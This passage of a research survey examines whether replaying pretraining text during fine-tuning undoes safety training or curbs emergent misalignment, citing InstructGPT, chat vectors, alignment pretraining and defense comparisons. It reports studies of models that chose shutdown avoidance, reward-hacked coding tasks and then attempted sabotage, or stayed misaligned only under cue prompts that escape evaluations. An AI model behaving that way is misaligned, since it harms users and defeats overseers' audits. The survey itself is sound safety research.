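The comparisons above measure how much pretrained ability each method keeps. But developers also fine-tune models to suppress some pretrained behaviors, such as repeating common falsehoods, stereotypes and abuse. A method that preserves pretrained behavior in general could preserve these too.

*Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) lists failures of models that have only been pretrained, including stereotypical bias, made-up facts, leaks of private information and help with illegal activities, and attributes them to undesirable content across the internet. A next-token loss rewards a model for predicting whatever the text contains, true or false. Ouyang and colleagues warn that the pretraining term in PPO-ptx may make some undesirable behavior more likely if the pretraining data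 contain it.

### When replay and fine-tuning disagree

Suppose web pages answer a certain question with a popular myth 60% of the time, while the fine-tuning examples always answer it correctly. Suppose also that a fifth of the training examples containing the question are replayed web text. If the model cannot distinguish web pages from conversations, it minimizes its loss by repeating the myth 0.2 × 60% = 12% of the time. If it can, it minimizes its loss by repeating the myth 60% of the time on web pages and never in conversations, so replay does no harm to people who use the model as a chatbot.

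The risk therefore depends partly on how well a model separates the two contexts, which may be harder for a small model, and on what the replay sample contains. A few hundred thousand tokens of random web text will rarely mention any particular myth, so replay at that scale is more likely to affect general habits, such as how readily the model repeats popular beliefs, than individual facts.

### Truthfulness in InstructGPT

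InstructGPT provides the closest published test, because OpenAI trained models with and without the pretraining term and measured more than their abilities. One measure was TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions, such as whether coughing can stop a heart attack, that invite common false answers. OpenAI posed the questions with three different prompts. The example prompt puts six answered questions before the real one. The instruction prompt contains instructions to avoid common myths and to reply "I have no comment" unless completely certain. The combined prompt contains both the examples and the instructions.

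The table shows the percentage of answers that an automatic judge rated as true.

| Prompt | Parameters | GPT-3 | PPO | PPO-ptx |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Examples | 1.3 billion | 31.2 | 54.6 | 29.7 |
| Examples | 6 billion | 22.0 | 58.6 | 47.6 |
| Examples | 175 billion | 28.4 | 75.5 | 71.2 |
| Instruction | 1.3 billion | 34.0 | 63.4 | 35.5 |
| Instruction | 6 billion | 41.4 | 92.8 | 73.3 |
| Instruction | 175 billion | 57.0 | 87.9 | 81.5 |
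| Combined | 1.3 billion | 33.5 | 80.7 | 32.2 |
| Combined | 6 billion | 34.8 | 76.0 | 49.4 |
| Combined | 175 billion | 43.8 | 94.4 | 61.0 |

PPO-ptx was less truthful than PPO in all nine comparisons. In the smallest model, the pretraining term removed nearly all of PPO's improvement over GPT-3. The largest model kept 91% of the improvement with the example prompt, but only about a third with the combined prompt. Human raters also found the smallest PPO-ptx model slightly worse than GPT-3 at giving true and informative answers.

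A model can raise its truthfulness score by declining to answer, since "I have no comment" counts as true. The judge therefore also rated whether each answer was informative. For the largest models, the two ratings together give this breakdown, in percent:

| Prompt | Method | True and informative | True but uninformative | False |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Examples | PPO | 75.2 | 0.3 | 24.5 |
| Examples | PPO-ptx | 68.9 | 2.3 | 28.8 |
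| Instruction | PPO | 38.2 | 49.7 | 12.1 |
| Instruction | PPO-ptx | 49.4 | 32.1 | 18.5 |
| Combined | PPO | 58.8 | 35.6 | 5.6 |
| Combined | PPO-ptx | 31.5 | 29.5 | 39.0 |

With the instruction prompt, PPO was more truthful mainly because it gave so many uninformative answers. PPO-ptx gave more answers that were both true and informative, but also somewhat more false ones. The same was true at 6 billion parameters, where 35.0% of PPO-ptx's answers were true and informative, compared with 18.7% of PPO's. PPO had the higher share of true and informative answers in the other seven comparisons. Refusals can't explain PPO's lead with the combined prompt, where PPO-ptx gave seven times as many false answers and far fewer useful ones.

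Some of the gap may come from how OpenAI chose and tested the models. It picked the final version of each by human ratings of response quality, so the PPO and PPO-ptx models may differ in learning rate as well as in the pretraining term. Both also started from supervised models with some pretraining text already mixed in, and OpenAI did not report TruthfulQA scores for an RL model fine-tuned without any. The paper gives one score per setting, and according to its acknowledgments, the automatic TruthfulQA measures overstated the gains of the PPO models. The largest PPO-ptx model was also less truthful with the combined prompt (61.0%) than with either half of it alone (71.2% and 81.5%), which the falsehoods in web text do not obviously explain.

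If the gap is real, PPO-ptx may have relearned falsehoods from the pretraining text, or it may have learned less of the truthfulness that human raters preferred because the pretraining term competes with the reward. Running PPO-ptx with pretraining text that excludes popular myths would help distinguish these explanations. If truthfulness stayed low, competition with the reward would be the more likely cause.

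### Toxicity and bias in InstructGPT

The other safety measures in the same paper give less reason to worry. To measure toxicity, OpenAI had each model continue 5,000 sentence openings that ranged from harmless to very offensive. An automatic classifier, the Perspective API, scored the continuations from 0 to 1. To measure bias, OpenAI compared the probabilities that a model gave to two sentences differing in one detail, such as whether a mechanic is "he" or "she". If the model favors one sentence with probability p, the score is the entropy

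$$H = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p).$$

An even split scores 1 bit, an 80/20 split scores 0.72, and complete certainty scores 0. A higher score counts as less biased. Winogender and CrowS-Pairs are the two collections of sentence pairs. The table gives results for the largest models.

| Measure | Instruction to the model | GPT-3 | PPO | PPO-ptx |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity (lower is better) | none | 0.231 | 0.228 | 0.234 |
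| Toxicity | be respectful | 0.233 | 0.205 | 0.196 |
| Toxicity | be biased and offensive | 0.285 | 0.427 | 0.400 |
| Winogender entropy (higher is better) | none | 0.735 | 0.618 | 0.737 |
| Winogender entropy | be respectful | 0.796 | 0.527 | 0.696 |
| CrowS-Pairs entropy | none | 0.410 | 0.326 | 0.413 |
| CrowS-Pairs entropy | be respectful | 0.362 | 0.270 | 0.243 |

The pretraining term made little difference to toxicity, but without an instruction, RLHF had barely reduced toxicity, so the term had almost no improvement to undo. When OpenAI asked for offensive text, both RLHF models produced much more of it than GPT-3 did because they followed instructions better, not because they had reverted to pretrained behavior. Under that instruction, PPO-ptx was more toxic than PPO at 6 billion parameters (0.512 versus 0.382), but PPO was more toxic among the largest models.

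On bias, PPO-ptx behaved almost exactly like GPT-3. Without an instruction, its entropy was within 0.01 of GPT-3's at all three model sizes on both collections, while PPO's was always lower. This is the paper's clearest sign that the pretraining term restores pretrained behavior, which counts as an improvement here.

Entropy measures how certain a model is, not which answer it favors. A model that assigns "she" an 80% probability for a mechanic has the same entropy as one that assigns "he" 80%. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that instructed models are more certain of their outputs whether or not those outputs are stereotypical. So the pretraining term may have restored GPT-3's level of uncertainty without reducing the model's bias.

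### Training chat models on raw text

Another way to test the worry is to train a finished chat model on plain text. In *Examining Forgetting in Continual Pre-training of Aligned Large Language Models*, Li and Lee (2024) trained Llama-2-7b-chat, which had already undergone supervised fine-tuning and RLHF, on 1 billion tokens of general text in Traditional Chinese, with no chat data mixed in. They then tested it in English and Chinese.

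The last column shows how far each score moved from the chat model's level back toward the level of the base model, which has had no chat training. Truthfulness is the share of probability the model assigns to true answers in TruthfulQA. Sentiment measures how positive the model's text is about various social groups, and repetition is the share of four-token sequences that are duplicates.

| Measure | Language | Base model | Chat model | Chat model after raw text | Return toward base |
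|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness (%) | English | 39.0 | 44.6 | 40.2 | 79% |
| Truthfulness (%) | Chinese | 45.9 | 49.7 | 48.5 | 32% |
| Toxic responses (%) | English | 20.30 | 0.03 | 0.05 | under 1% |
| Toxic responses (%) | Chinese | 24.80 | 0.22 | 5.74 | 22% |
| Sentiment | English | 0.41 | 0.66 | 0.52 | 56% |
| Sentiment | Chinese | 0.23 | 0.69 | 0.34 | 76% |
| Repetition (%) | English | 84.3 | 8.0 | 13.7 | 7% |
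| Repetition (%) | Chinese | 79.6 | 10.3 | 55.2 | 65% |

Every measure moved toward the base model's level, but the model kept its knowledge (MMLU accuracy rose from 46.6% to 49.1%). It lost most of the English truthfulness it had gained from chat training, even though the new text was Chinese, while toxicity returned only in Chinese.

Part of that rise may come from a switch to Chinese rather than a loss of restraint, since the chat model may never have learned to be as careful in Chinese as in English. In a separate test, the original chat model answered 99% of Chinese prompts in English, but after training on the raw text it answered 83.5% of them in Chinese. Li and Lee tried several ways of limiting the change, and the variants that answered in Chinese more often tended to be more toxic. A model trained with one version of LoRA answered in Chinese 29% of the time and was toxic 0.8% of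 the time. With a higher learning rate, the figures were 91% and 8.0%.

Huang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Chat Vector*, trained 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 models on 3.1 billion tokens of Chinese text from relatively clean sources, such as news, Wikipedia and government reports, and then on about 80,000 instruction examples. They gave the models 200 prompts in each of seven areas, including insults, crime and privacy, and had GPT-3.5 judge the responses. On average across the areas, 21.4% of responses were unsafe when training started from the base model and 7.9% when it started from the chat model. Much of the chat model's safety training therefore survived both stages. The comparison does not include the original chat model, so it does not show how much was lost.

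Huang and colleagues propose training the base model on the raw text and adding the chat training afterwards by arithmetic:

$$\theta_{\mathrm{new}} = \theta_{\mathrm{text}} + (\theta_{\mathrm{chat}} - \theta_{\mathrm{base}}).$$

The difference in parentheses is the chat vector, the change in weights that turned the base model into the chat model. Training on raw text cannot weaken this vector because it is added afterward. With the vector added after both the text and instruction stages, only 3.4% of responses were unsafe. Without the instruction stage, the model often answered in a different language from the prompt, and only 63% of its safety answers were in Chinese.

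These experiments are much harsher than replay. The models were trained on raw text alone for billions of tokens, whereas replay keeps the fine-tuning data in the mixture, which counteracts any return to pretrained behavior. The damage also may not come from bad content in the text. *Unforgotten Safety* (2025) points out that models can lose their safety training even when the new data are harmless. To attribute the loss to web text in particular, a developer would need to compare it with the effect of equally long training on other data.

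No published study seems to have given one model the same safety training with different fractions of raw web text and measured refusals, toxicity and truthfulness each time. Riemer and colleagues, for example, replayed web text into chat models but measured forgetting on general benchmarks.

The closest evidence on refusals comes from *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning* (2026), which mixed in harmless requests instead of web text. It compared training a model with 8 billion parameters only on jailbreaks, prompts that disguise a harmful request, with training it on the same jailbreaks plus an equal number of similarly disguised harmless prompts. Adding the harmless prompts raised the jailbreak success rate from 2.1% to 5.1%, or from 3.1% to 7.9% with randomly chosen jailbreaks, but it cut wrongful refusals of disguised harmless requests from 74–84% to 30–51%. Weaker refusals after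 mixing can therefore be partly an improvement, and a test of replay would need to count both kinds of error. Ordinary web text contains few requests of either kind, so the effect of mixing it in could be much smaller.

### Do models return to pretraining by themselves?

Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, argue that language models are elastic, meaning that further training tends to pull them back toward their pretrained behavior. Their theory treats a model as a program that compresses its training data. Let $D_1$ be the pretraining data and $D_2$ the much smaller alignment data. As the model takes in a small third dataset, its compression of both gets worse, at rates that satisfy

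$$\text{rate for } D_2 \;\approx\; \text{constant} \times \frac{|D_1|}{|D_2|} \times \text{rate for } D_1.$$

If the pretraining dataset is 100,000 times as large as the alignment dataset, the fit to the alignment data deteriorates roughly 100,000 times faster than the fit to the pretraining data. On this account, any further training threatens alignment far more than it threatens pretrained behavior, and replaying pretraining data increases that imbalance.

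However, the theory is a poor guide to exact amounts. It treats the datasets as compressed jointly and ignores the learning rate and the order of training, though the order is why a small fine-tuning set can change a model so much. It also assumes a particular statistical distribution for the data, an assumption that Ji and colleagues name as the theory's main limitation.

Their experiments support part of the idea. In one, they fine-tuned models in stages and saved a version after each stage. In all 27 comparisons, training a later version on an earlier version's answers gave a lower loss than training the earlier version on the later version's answers. Moving backward was easier than moving forward by this measure, but some of the differences were tiny, and the earlier answers may have been more predictable.

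In another experiment, Ji and colleagues trained models on 1,000 to 10,000 examples of safe answers and then on 100 to 2,000 unsafe ones. Models with more safe training lost their safety faster at first, and then the decline leveled off. The initial drop was steeper in larger models and those with more pretraining. Ji and colleagues interpret the leveling off as the models nearing their pretrained behavior, where they resist further change.

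None of these experiments replayed pretraining text. They show that a small number of unsafe examples that directly contradict the safety training can undo alignment, but not whether web text can do the same. The size trend also doesn't clearly hold for InstructGPT, where the largest PPO-ptx model kept more of its truthfulness than the smallest. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) extends the theory to individual training examples. If some examples cause more reversion than others, which texts a developer replays could matter as much as how many.

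If elasticity is real, the natural precaution is to replay alignment data as well. *Unforgotten Safety* tested this kind of protection on three models as they learned mathematics, sentiment classification or coding. DER, which replays stored examples and trains the model to reproduce its earlier outputs on them, gave the best balance between safety and performance on the new task. It worked even when a large share of the new data was harmful. A developer who replays web text could add such examples to the same mixture, but the study did not test that combination.

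### Filtering and labeling the replayed text

Ouyang and colleagues suggest filtering toxic content out of the pretraining mix, citing a 2021 method by Ngo and colleagues that removes documents that make a language model likely to produce certain trigger phrases. Models pretrained on the remaining documents generated less harmful text but were slightly worse at language modeling. OpenAI did not try the filter with PPO-ptx, and apparently nobody else has published such a test.

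Filtering replay data should be more practical than filtering pretraining data. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes experiments on curating pretraining data as expensive, error-prone and slow to give results. A replay sample may be a million times smaller than the full corpus, so a developer could have a strong model read every document and test several filters in short runs.

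A toxicity filter would do little for truthfulness, though, because a web page can repeat a medical myth without being toxic. Truthfulness is where InstructGPT's pretraining term appeared to do the most harm. Filtering also changes what replay protects, as using self-generated text does. Ouyang and colleagues cite evidence that attempts to make models less toxic can make them worse at modeling text from under-represented groups, because toxicity labels correlate with who wrote the text. If the filter removes most text in a dialect, replay will no longer preserve the model's ability to handle that dialect.

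Labeling avoids some of this loss by keeping the bad text and marking it. In conditional training, an automatic scorer R rates each piece of text, and the training program puts a control token c in front of it, which means "good" if the score is above a threshold and "bad" otherwise. The model then minimizes

$$-\log \pi_\theta(x \mid c(x)),$$

so it learns to predict both kinds of text but associates them with different tokens. When people use the model, the developer puts the "good" token in front of the prompt. In terms of the earlier example, the token makes it easier for the model to tell apart two contexts that it might otherwise confuse.

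*Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (2023) compared conditional training with four other ways of using such scores throughout pretraining. Conditional training gave the best results overall, and its models were about as capable as those from ordinary pretraining. But filtering gave better results on a programming test, and a method that directly lowers the probability of bad text held up better when testers tried to provoke toxic output. The paper also mentions later work that got good results on toxicity by labeling only a fraction of the pretraining data.

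That last finding is encouraging for replay, which uses only a small amount of text. But a model that has never seen the control tokens would have to learn them from a small sample during fine-tuning, while its existing behavior comes from unlabeled text. It is unclear whether the model would then learn to keep the two kinds of text apart.

### Pretraining data that are safer to replay

A developer who controls pretraining can change the corpus itself, so that a return to pretrained behavior is less of a problem. *Safety Pretraining* (2025) does this with small models and adds tags to harmful text during pretraining. Its baseline models follow the common practice of pretraining on raw web data and adding safety examples during instruction tuning, so the comparison can show what safer pretraining adds. Tagged completions also make up 10% of the paper's instruction data, which carries the labels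 from pretraining into instruction tuning.

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, ran a larger experiment on how text about AI affects a model's behavior. They pretrained four models with 6.9 billion parameters on about 550 billion tokens each. The first model's corpus was ordinary web text and other standard data. For the second, they used a list of blocked terms to remove most discussion of AI, along with unfavorable portrayals of other intelligent non-humans, about 9% of the data in total. For the third and fourth, they added about 1% synthetic documents to the ordinary corpus. These documents show AI systems in high-stakes situations, behaving well in one corpus and badly in the other.

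They then told each model that it was an AI assistant and gave it scenarios with two possible actions. The bad action always had some practical appeal, such as avoiding a shutdown or gaining resources. The table shows how often the models chose the bad action before any post-training. The synthetic documents covered situations like those in the first set of questions but not the second.

| Pretraining data | Questions with matching documents | Questions without |
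|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

Adding good examples worked much better than removing bad ones, and the benefit extended to questions that the documents did not cover. After identical post-training, and with a prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless behavior, the model trained on good examples chose the bad action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the ordinary model. The added documents lowered average scores on seven ability benchmarks by at most 4 points. These results come from multiple-choice questions about hypothetical situations, so they do not measure how a model would act over a long task.

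Surprisingly, after post-training, the model trained on text about badly behaved AI chose the bad action less often than the ordinary model did. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to undesirable behavior may make that behavior easier to target in post-training. If so, removing every bad example from the corpus or the replay mix could sometimes be counterproductive.

The most useful finding for replay is that adding the good documents only in the last 10% of base-model training gave most of the benefit. A developer can therefore apply the method to an existing base model without repeating all of pretraining. The finding also makes it plausible that such documents would still have an effect in a replay mixture during fine-tuning, where they would be a small addition to the web text. Ouyang and colleagues proposed a related idea in 2022, which was to add synthetic instructions to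 the pretraining mix.

Replay might also protect good behavior that came from pretraining. In Tice and colleagues' experiment, the model pretrained on good examples became slightly worse after post-training. They attribute this to the safety data, which dealt mostly with misuse and toxicity, while the pretraining documents dealt with deception and power-seeking. Replaying some of those documents during post-training could test whether the decline was ordinary forgetting.

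## Whether mixing stops narrow training from spreading to other behavior

Unwanted behavior can also come from the fine-tuning data and spread to situations the data did not cover. Most experiments on this problem mix in chat data, and very few use pretraining text.

### Emergent misalignment

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI chat model, on 6,000 requests for Python code, each answered with code containing a security flaw that the user had not asked for and was not told about. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) recounts that the model then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code. Betley's team named this emergent misalignment. Models trained on secure answers to the same requests stayed aligned, as did models trained on insecure answers that the user had requested for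 a legitimate purpose, such as teaching.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, got the same effect by training models on wrong advice about health, law, personal finance and other subjects. After training on wrong advice about car maintenance, GPT-4o suggested robbing a bank when asked for quick ways to make money. The team broke the model's activations (its internal numerical states) into recognizable features. One feature, which in web text responds mostly to quotes from morally questionable characters, became more active in every misaligned model they examined. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it suppressed the misalignment in the fine-tuned models.

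Their explanation is that a model learns characters in pretraining, some of them bad. Fine-tuning on bad answers strengthens a character who gives bad advice, because this makes those answers more likely and so lowers the loss, but it also strengthens the character's other bad habits. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) traces similar features in four open models to web documents about villains and domination. *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard* adds that a model can learn the narrow behavior alone, but the general version is more stable and more efficient.

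It is still unclear how common the effect is. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found it consistently in only 2 of 12 open models, and it was concentrated in models above 200 billion parameters. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, reproduced the effect but found that it depends heavily on superficial properties of the datasets.

### Mixing in chat data

Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, looked for a defense that a company selling fine-tuning could apply to its customers' data. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5 chat models with 7 and 32 billion parameters on four datasets of 5,400 examples each, containing insecure code or subtly harmful legal, medical or security advice. They added harmless requests, paired with good answers, from WildGuardMix, a mostly synthetic instruction dataset. The paper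 calls this safety data, but it is ordinary chat data, not pretraining text.

Another model scored the answers to 24 general questions for alignment and coherence, each on a scale from 0 to 100. An answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 on alignment and above 50 on coherence. The table gives averages over the four datasets, in percent. "Trained domain" is the share of misaligned answers to new questions from the dataset's own subject. This share measures how well the model learned what the customer was teaching it, so a good defense leaves the share unchanged.

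| Chat data added, relative to the harmful data | 7B: misaligned on general questions | 7B: incoherent on general questions | 7B: trained domain | 32B: misaligned on general questions | 32B: trained domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.8 | 18.1 | 35.7 | 30.3 | 44.4 |
| 1% | 10.1 | 12.1 | 35.6 | 20.9 | 40.7 |
| 5% | 2.2 | 18.5 | 35.5 | 5.2 | 41.2 |
| 20% | 1.2 | 29.6 | 35.6 | 1.6 | 40.9 |
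| 50% | 0.4 | 26.4 | 35.3 | 1.0 | 40.7 |

Adding 5% chat data removed 88% of the general misalignment in the smaller model and 83% in the larger one. The smaller model learned its narrow task as well as before, while the larger one scored about 3 points lower. The main drawback was incoherence, which reached 30% in the smaller model with 20% chat data. Incoherent answers can't count as misaligned, so part of the improvement may come from the scoring rule when the share of chat data is high.

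Having the original model write the answers to the chat prompts avoided this problem. With 5% of this data, 12.9% of the smaller model's answers were incoherent and 2.4% were misaligned. This fits the earlier evidence that training a model on its own text disrupts it less than training it on text from elsewhere.

Kaczér and colleagues also tried to choose the chat examples that would help most. They scored each example d by

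$$s_d = \frac{\overline{\mathcal{L}}_{\mathrm{mis}}(d) - \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{aligned}}(d)}{\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{aligned}}(d) + \varepsilon},$$

where $\overline{\mathcal{L}}_{\mathrm{mis}}$ is the average loss of several deliberately misaligned models on the answer, $\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{aligned}}$ is the loss of the aligned model, and ε keeps very small losses from dominating the ranking. A high score marks an answer that a misaligned model finds much harder to predict. They trained the misaligned models on other subjects than the one under test, and dropped refusals from the selection because these made the tuned model less coherent.

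### Chat data against other defenses

The next table compares mixing in 5% chat data with four other defenses. The last column shows average accuracy on three versions of a harmless task that redefines the arithmetic signs, for instance by swapping plus and times.

| Defense | 7B: misaligned on general questions | 7B: trained domain | 32B: misaligned on general questions | 32B: trained domain | Redefined arithmetic |
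|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.8 | 35.7 | 30.3 | 44.4 | 34.0 |
| Random chat data | 2.2 | 35.5 | 5.2 | 41.2 | 33.9 |
| Selected chat data | 1.0 | 36.3 | 4.5 | 40.7 | 35.7 |
| KL penalty | 1.6 | 19.2 | 2.8 | 18.7 | 0.3 |
| Persona vector | 0.8 | 22.8 | 0.6 | 13.1 | 35.3 |
| Inoculation prompt | 11.5 | 34.6 | 4.5 | 31.7 | 35.6 |
| Penalty on activation changes | 18.8 | 36.0 | not reported | not reported | 34.0 |

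The persona vector method adds an "evil" direction to the activations during training to reduce the pressure on the weights to shift that way. The direction is then removed after training. Inoculation prompting does something similar by telling the model during training that it is an evil assistant.

Kaczér and colleagues conclude that selected chat data is the best defense overall. But in the larger model, selected data did only slightly better than random data at the 5% dose. When they left the refusals in the selected data, 11.3% of that model's answers were misaligned, much worse than with random data. Each figure comes from a single run, so small differences may be noise.

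The KL penalty stopped most of the spread but halved learning in the trained domain and prevented the model from learning the redefined arithmetic at all. It was computed on the fine-tuning examples themselves, so it limited the intended change as well as the unwanted one. On questions in Faroese, a more realistic task, the penalty did no harm. *Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy* describes applying the penalty to other subjects instead, which produced models that gave bad medical advice but answered general questions normally. But according to Kaczér and colleagues, a little more training without the penalty lets the misalignment spread.

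Reinforcement learning on grade-school mathematics raised a 3-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 66.3% to 90.7% with no defense and to 91.3% with 5% chat data. With the persona vector at the strength used above, accuracy fell to 38.3%.

Mixing in correct answers on the same subject as the harmful data seems to protect less than mixing in general chat. Wang and colleagues trained GPT-4o on sets of 6,000 answers that mixed right and wrong ones. Misalignment appeared once 25% of the health advice or 75% of the code was wrong. Three correct health answers for every wrong one did not fully prevent it, whereas in Qwen, one general chat example for every twenty harmful ones removed most of it. The models and tests differ, but general chat may protect more because it resembles the test questions and directly trains the model to answer them well.

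Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, mixed UltraChat conversations into fine-tuning data made up of harmful financial, medical and sports advice. The models were still misaligned, and the subject of the advice affected the misalignment far more than mixing did. The appendix heading calls the added text pretraining data, but UltraChat is chat data. Azarbal and colleagues compared seven ways of using limited alignment data to prevent emergent misalignment and similar failures, and found a consistent tradeoff between capabilities and alignment.

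Stopping training early may work about as well as mixing, without extra data. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, models mastered the narrow task before they became misaligned. Stopping at that point avoided misalignment in most cases and kept over 90% of task performance.

### Misalignment that returns with a cue

A model can pass the general questions and still be misaligned when a prompt resembles the harmful data. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on insecure code mixed with chat data, which consisted of prompts from a public collection and answers by GPT-4.1. They then asked eight general questions both without a system prompt and with one that told the model to fill in a template and write its answer as a Python string.

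| Insecure code in the mixture | GPT-4o: ordinary prompt | GPT-4o: coding prompt | GPT-4.1: ordinary prompt | GPT-4.1: coding prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | under 0.4% | 22.3% | under 2.1% | 31.2% |
| 90% | under 0.4% | 25.0% | under 2.1% | 43.3% |

Mixing in 10% chat data was enough to make the models look aligned on ordinary prompts. But raising the chat share from 10% to 80% barely reduced GPT-4o's misalignment under the coding prompt. Some misalignment remained even when insecure code made up only 5% of the mixture.

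The same thing happened when the harmful and harmless examples looked alike. Dubiński and colleagues trained models on recipes in which every fish dish contained a poisonous ingredient and every other dish was safe. GPT-4o trained on 20% poisonous recipes gave no misaligned answers to the general questions, and its accuracy on TruthfulQA did not drop. When they changed the prompt "I feel bored on a road trip" to "I feel bored on a fishing trip", 8.7% of its answers were misaligned.

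As in the earlier example of a myth on web pages, a model that can tell two kinds of training text apart can behave badly on one and well on the other, however much of the good kind it sees. The problem is that the model can draw the line in the wrong place, for example by treating a question about gender roles as a coding task because the answer has to be a Python string.

Training on chat data afterwards worked better than mixing. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on insecure code alone, then on 10,000 chat examples. Misalignment under the coding prompt fell to 0.41%, still about ten times the rate without that prompt. Forgetting may contribute to this drop, since the last stage contains no insecure code to reinforce the bad behavior, but it could equally erase a narrow skill that the developer wanted to keep. Wang and colleagues found that training a misaligned GPT-4o on about 120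 examples of secure code reduced misalignment on general questions to 0.1% and also made the model less likely to write insecure code. Rao and colleagues dispute how quick such recoveries are, because the rapid recovery in their experiments largely disappeared once they controlled for response length.

Cues also matter in more realistic training. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Reward Mismatches in RL Cause Emergent Misalignment*, discusses an Anthropic experiment in which a model learned to cheat in real coding environments and then attempted sabotage. RLHF on ordinary chat prompts made the model behave well in chat tests, but it remained misaligned when it worked as an agent.

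Dubiński and colleagues still think mixing can be worthwhile, because it often removes misalignment on ordinary prompts and makes it less frequent on prompts with cues. Their results mean that a developer who mixes in chat data should also test the model on prompts that resemble the riskiest training examples in format and subject. Testing internal features might also help, because in Wang and colleagues' mixtures, the feature for questionable characters became more active when only 5% of the data was bad, while the misalignment score was still zero.

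### Pretraining text and the traces of narrow training

Minder and colleagues provide the main evidence on real pretraining text, though their test concerns false facts and not misalignment. They studied the marks that narrow fine-tuning leaves in a model's activations, as follows:

1. Run the model before and after fine-tuning on 10,000 ordinary web texts that have nothing to do with the fine-tuning data.
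2. Subtract the old activations from the new ones at each of the first five tokens, and average over the texts.
3. Translate the average difference into the words it most resembles, or add it to the activations while the model writes and see what comes out.

For a model trained on false facts about baking, the words were about cooking and the text read like a baking manual. An AI agent given these words and text for each of 33 fine-tuned models identified the broad purpose of the training 91% of the time. An agent that could only chat with the models did so 39% of the time, even with 50 attempts at questioning them.

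Minder and colleagues suspect overfitting. Every document in a narrow dataset shares a theme, so a model can lower its loss by representing that theme all the time. When they replaced the part of the activations along the direction representing the theme with its value before fine-tuning, the loss rose on the fine-tuning data. On web text, the loss fell in two of the three models, as one would expect if constantly representing the theme had raised it there.

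They then mixed web pages from C4 into 40,000 documents containing false facts and trained three models with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters. Adding one web page for every ten documents, a replay fraction of 9%, weakened the traces substantially. With equal amounts of web pages and documents, the agent could no longer reliably identify the purpose of the training. Llama 3.2 1B lost its traces at the lowest proportion of web pages but also learned the false facts less well. Mixing impaired the other two models' learning of the false facts much less.

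Replay helps developers who want less drift, since it stopped the fine-tuning theme from appearing in unrelated text. But it makes auditing harder, because the false beliefs largely remained in two of the models while the evidence of them faded. Minder and colleagues say they cannot be sure that no further issues remain.

Nobody seems to have published a test of whether replaying pretraining text stops emergent misalignment. Kaczér and colleagues only suggest selecting useful examples from a pretraining corpus as future work. The trace experiments give some reason for hope, because they show that narrow training affects how a model processes web text, and replay would oppose that effect. But a model could learn to be malicious only in conversations, which replaying random web pages would do little to prevent. This seems quite likely, given how readily the behavior of Dubiński and colleagues'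 models came to depend on the prompt's format.

Changing the data used in pretraining did not help much either. Tice and colleagues fine-tuned their four models on harmful medical, financial and sports advice, and all four became misaligned on each dataset, including the model whose pretraining data included documents about well-behaved AI. They did not replay those documents during the harmful fine-tuning, so the experiment did not test whether replay would help.

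The content of pretraining may still affect how far misbehavior spreads. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) used artificial tasks with an "aligned" and a "misaligned" version of each, and varied the misaligned share of the pretraining data from 32.5% to 100%. The share made little difference for an easy task, but for a hard one, the ratio of the effect in other domains to the effect in the trained domain rose from about 0.20 to 0.37. Replayed web text contains both villains and decent characters, so a developer's choice of texts to replay could matter too.

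### Preserved accuracy and preserved aims

Emergent misalignment resembles goal misgeneralization in that the training data fit more than one rule, but differs in that the data are themselves bad. Insecure answers to coding requests are consistent with both "write insecure code" and "be malicious", and the second rule is apparently easier for the model to learn.

General chat data directly contradicts the rule "be malicious", which probably explains why so little of it is needed. The few CoinRun levels with a randomly placed coin work the same way. But chat data doesn't contradict a third rule, "be malicious when the prompt looks like code", and Dubiński and colleagues' models behaved much as if they had learned that rule. Mixing rules out only the goals that the added data contradicts. Shah and colleagues list more diverse training data as a natural remedy for goal misgeneralization, but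 the added data must include situations where the intended and unintended goals lead to different actions.

Most of the gains from replay and pretraining losses, including those from FLYP and those that Kotha and Liang found, are gains in accuracy. Accuracy tests measure whether the model can still do the task, and a model with the wrong aim could pass them whenever that aim and the intended one call for the same answer. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* points out that a more capable model may even pursue the wrong aim more effectively.

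No published experiment appears to have tested replay or a pretraining loss on an agent or language model whose learned goal differs from the intended one. The nearest case is Kim and colleagues' test with birds, where the model still came to rely more on backgrounds when fine-tuned with CLIP's own pretraining loss. But that model was a classifier using a shortcut, not an agent pursuing a goal.

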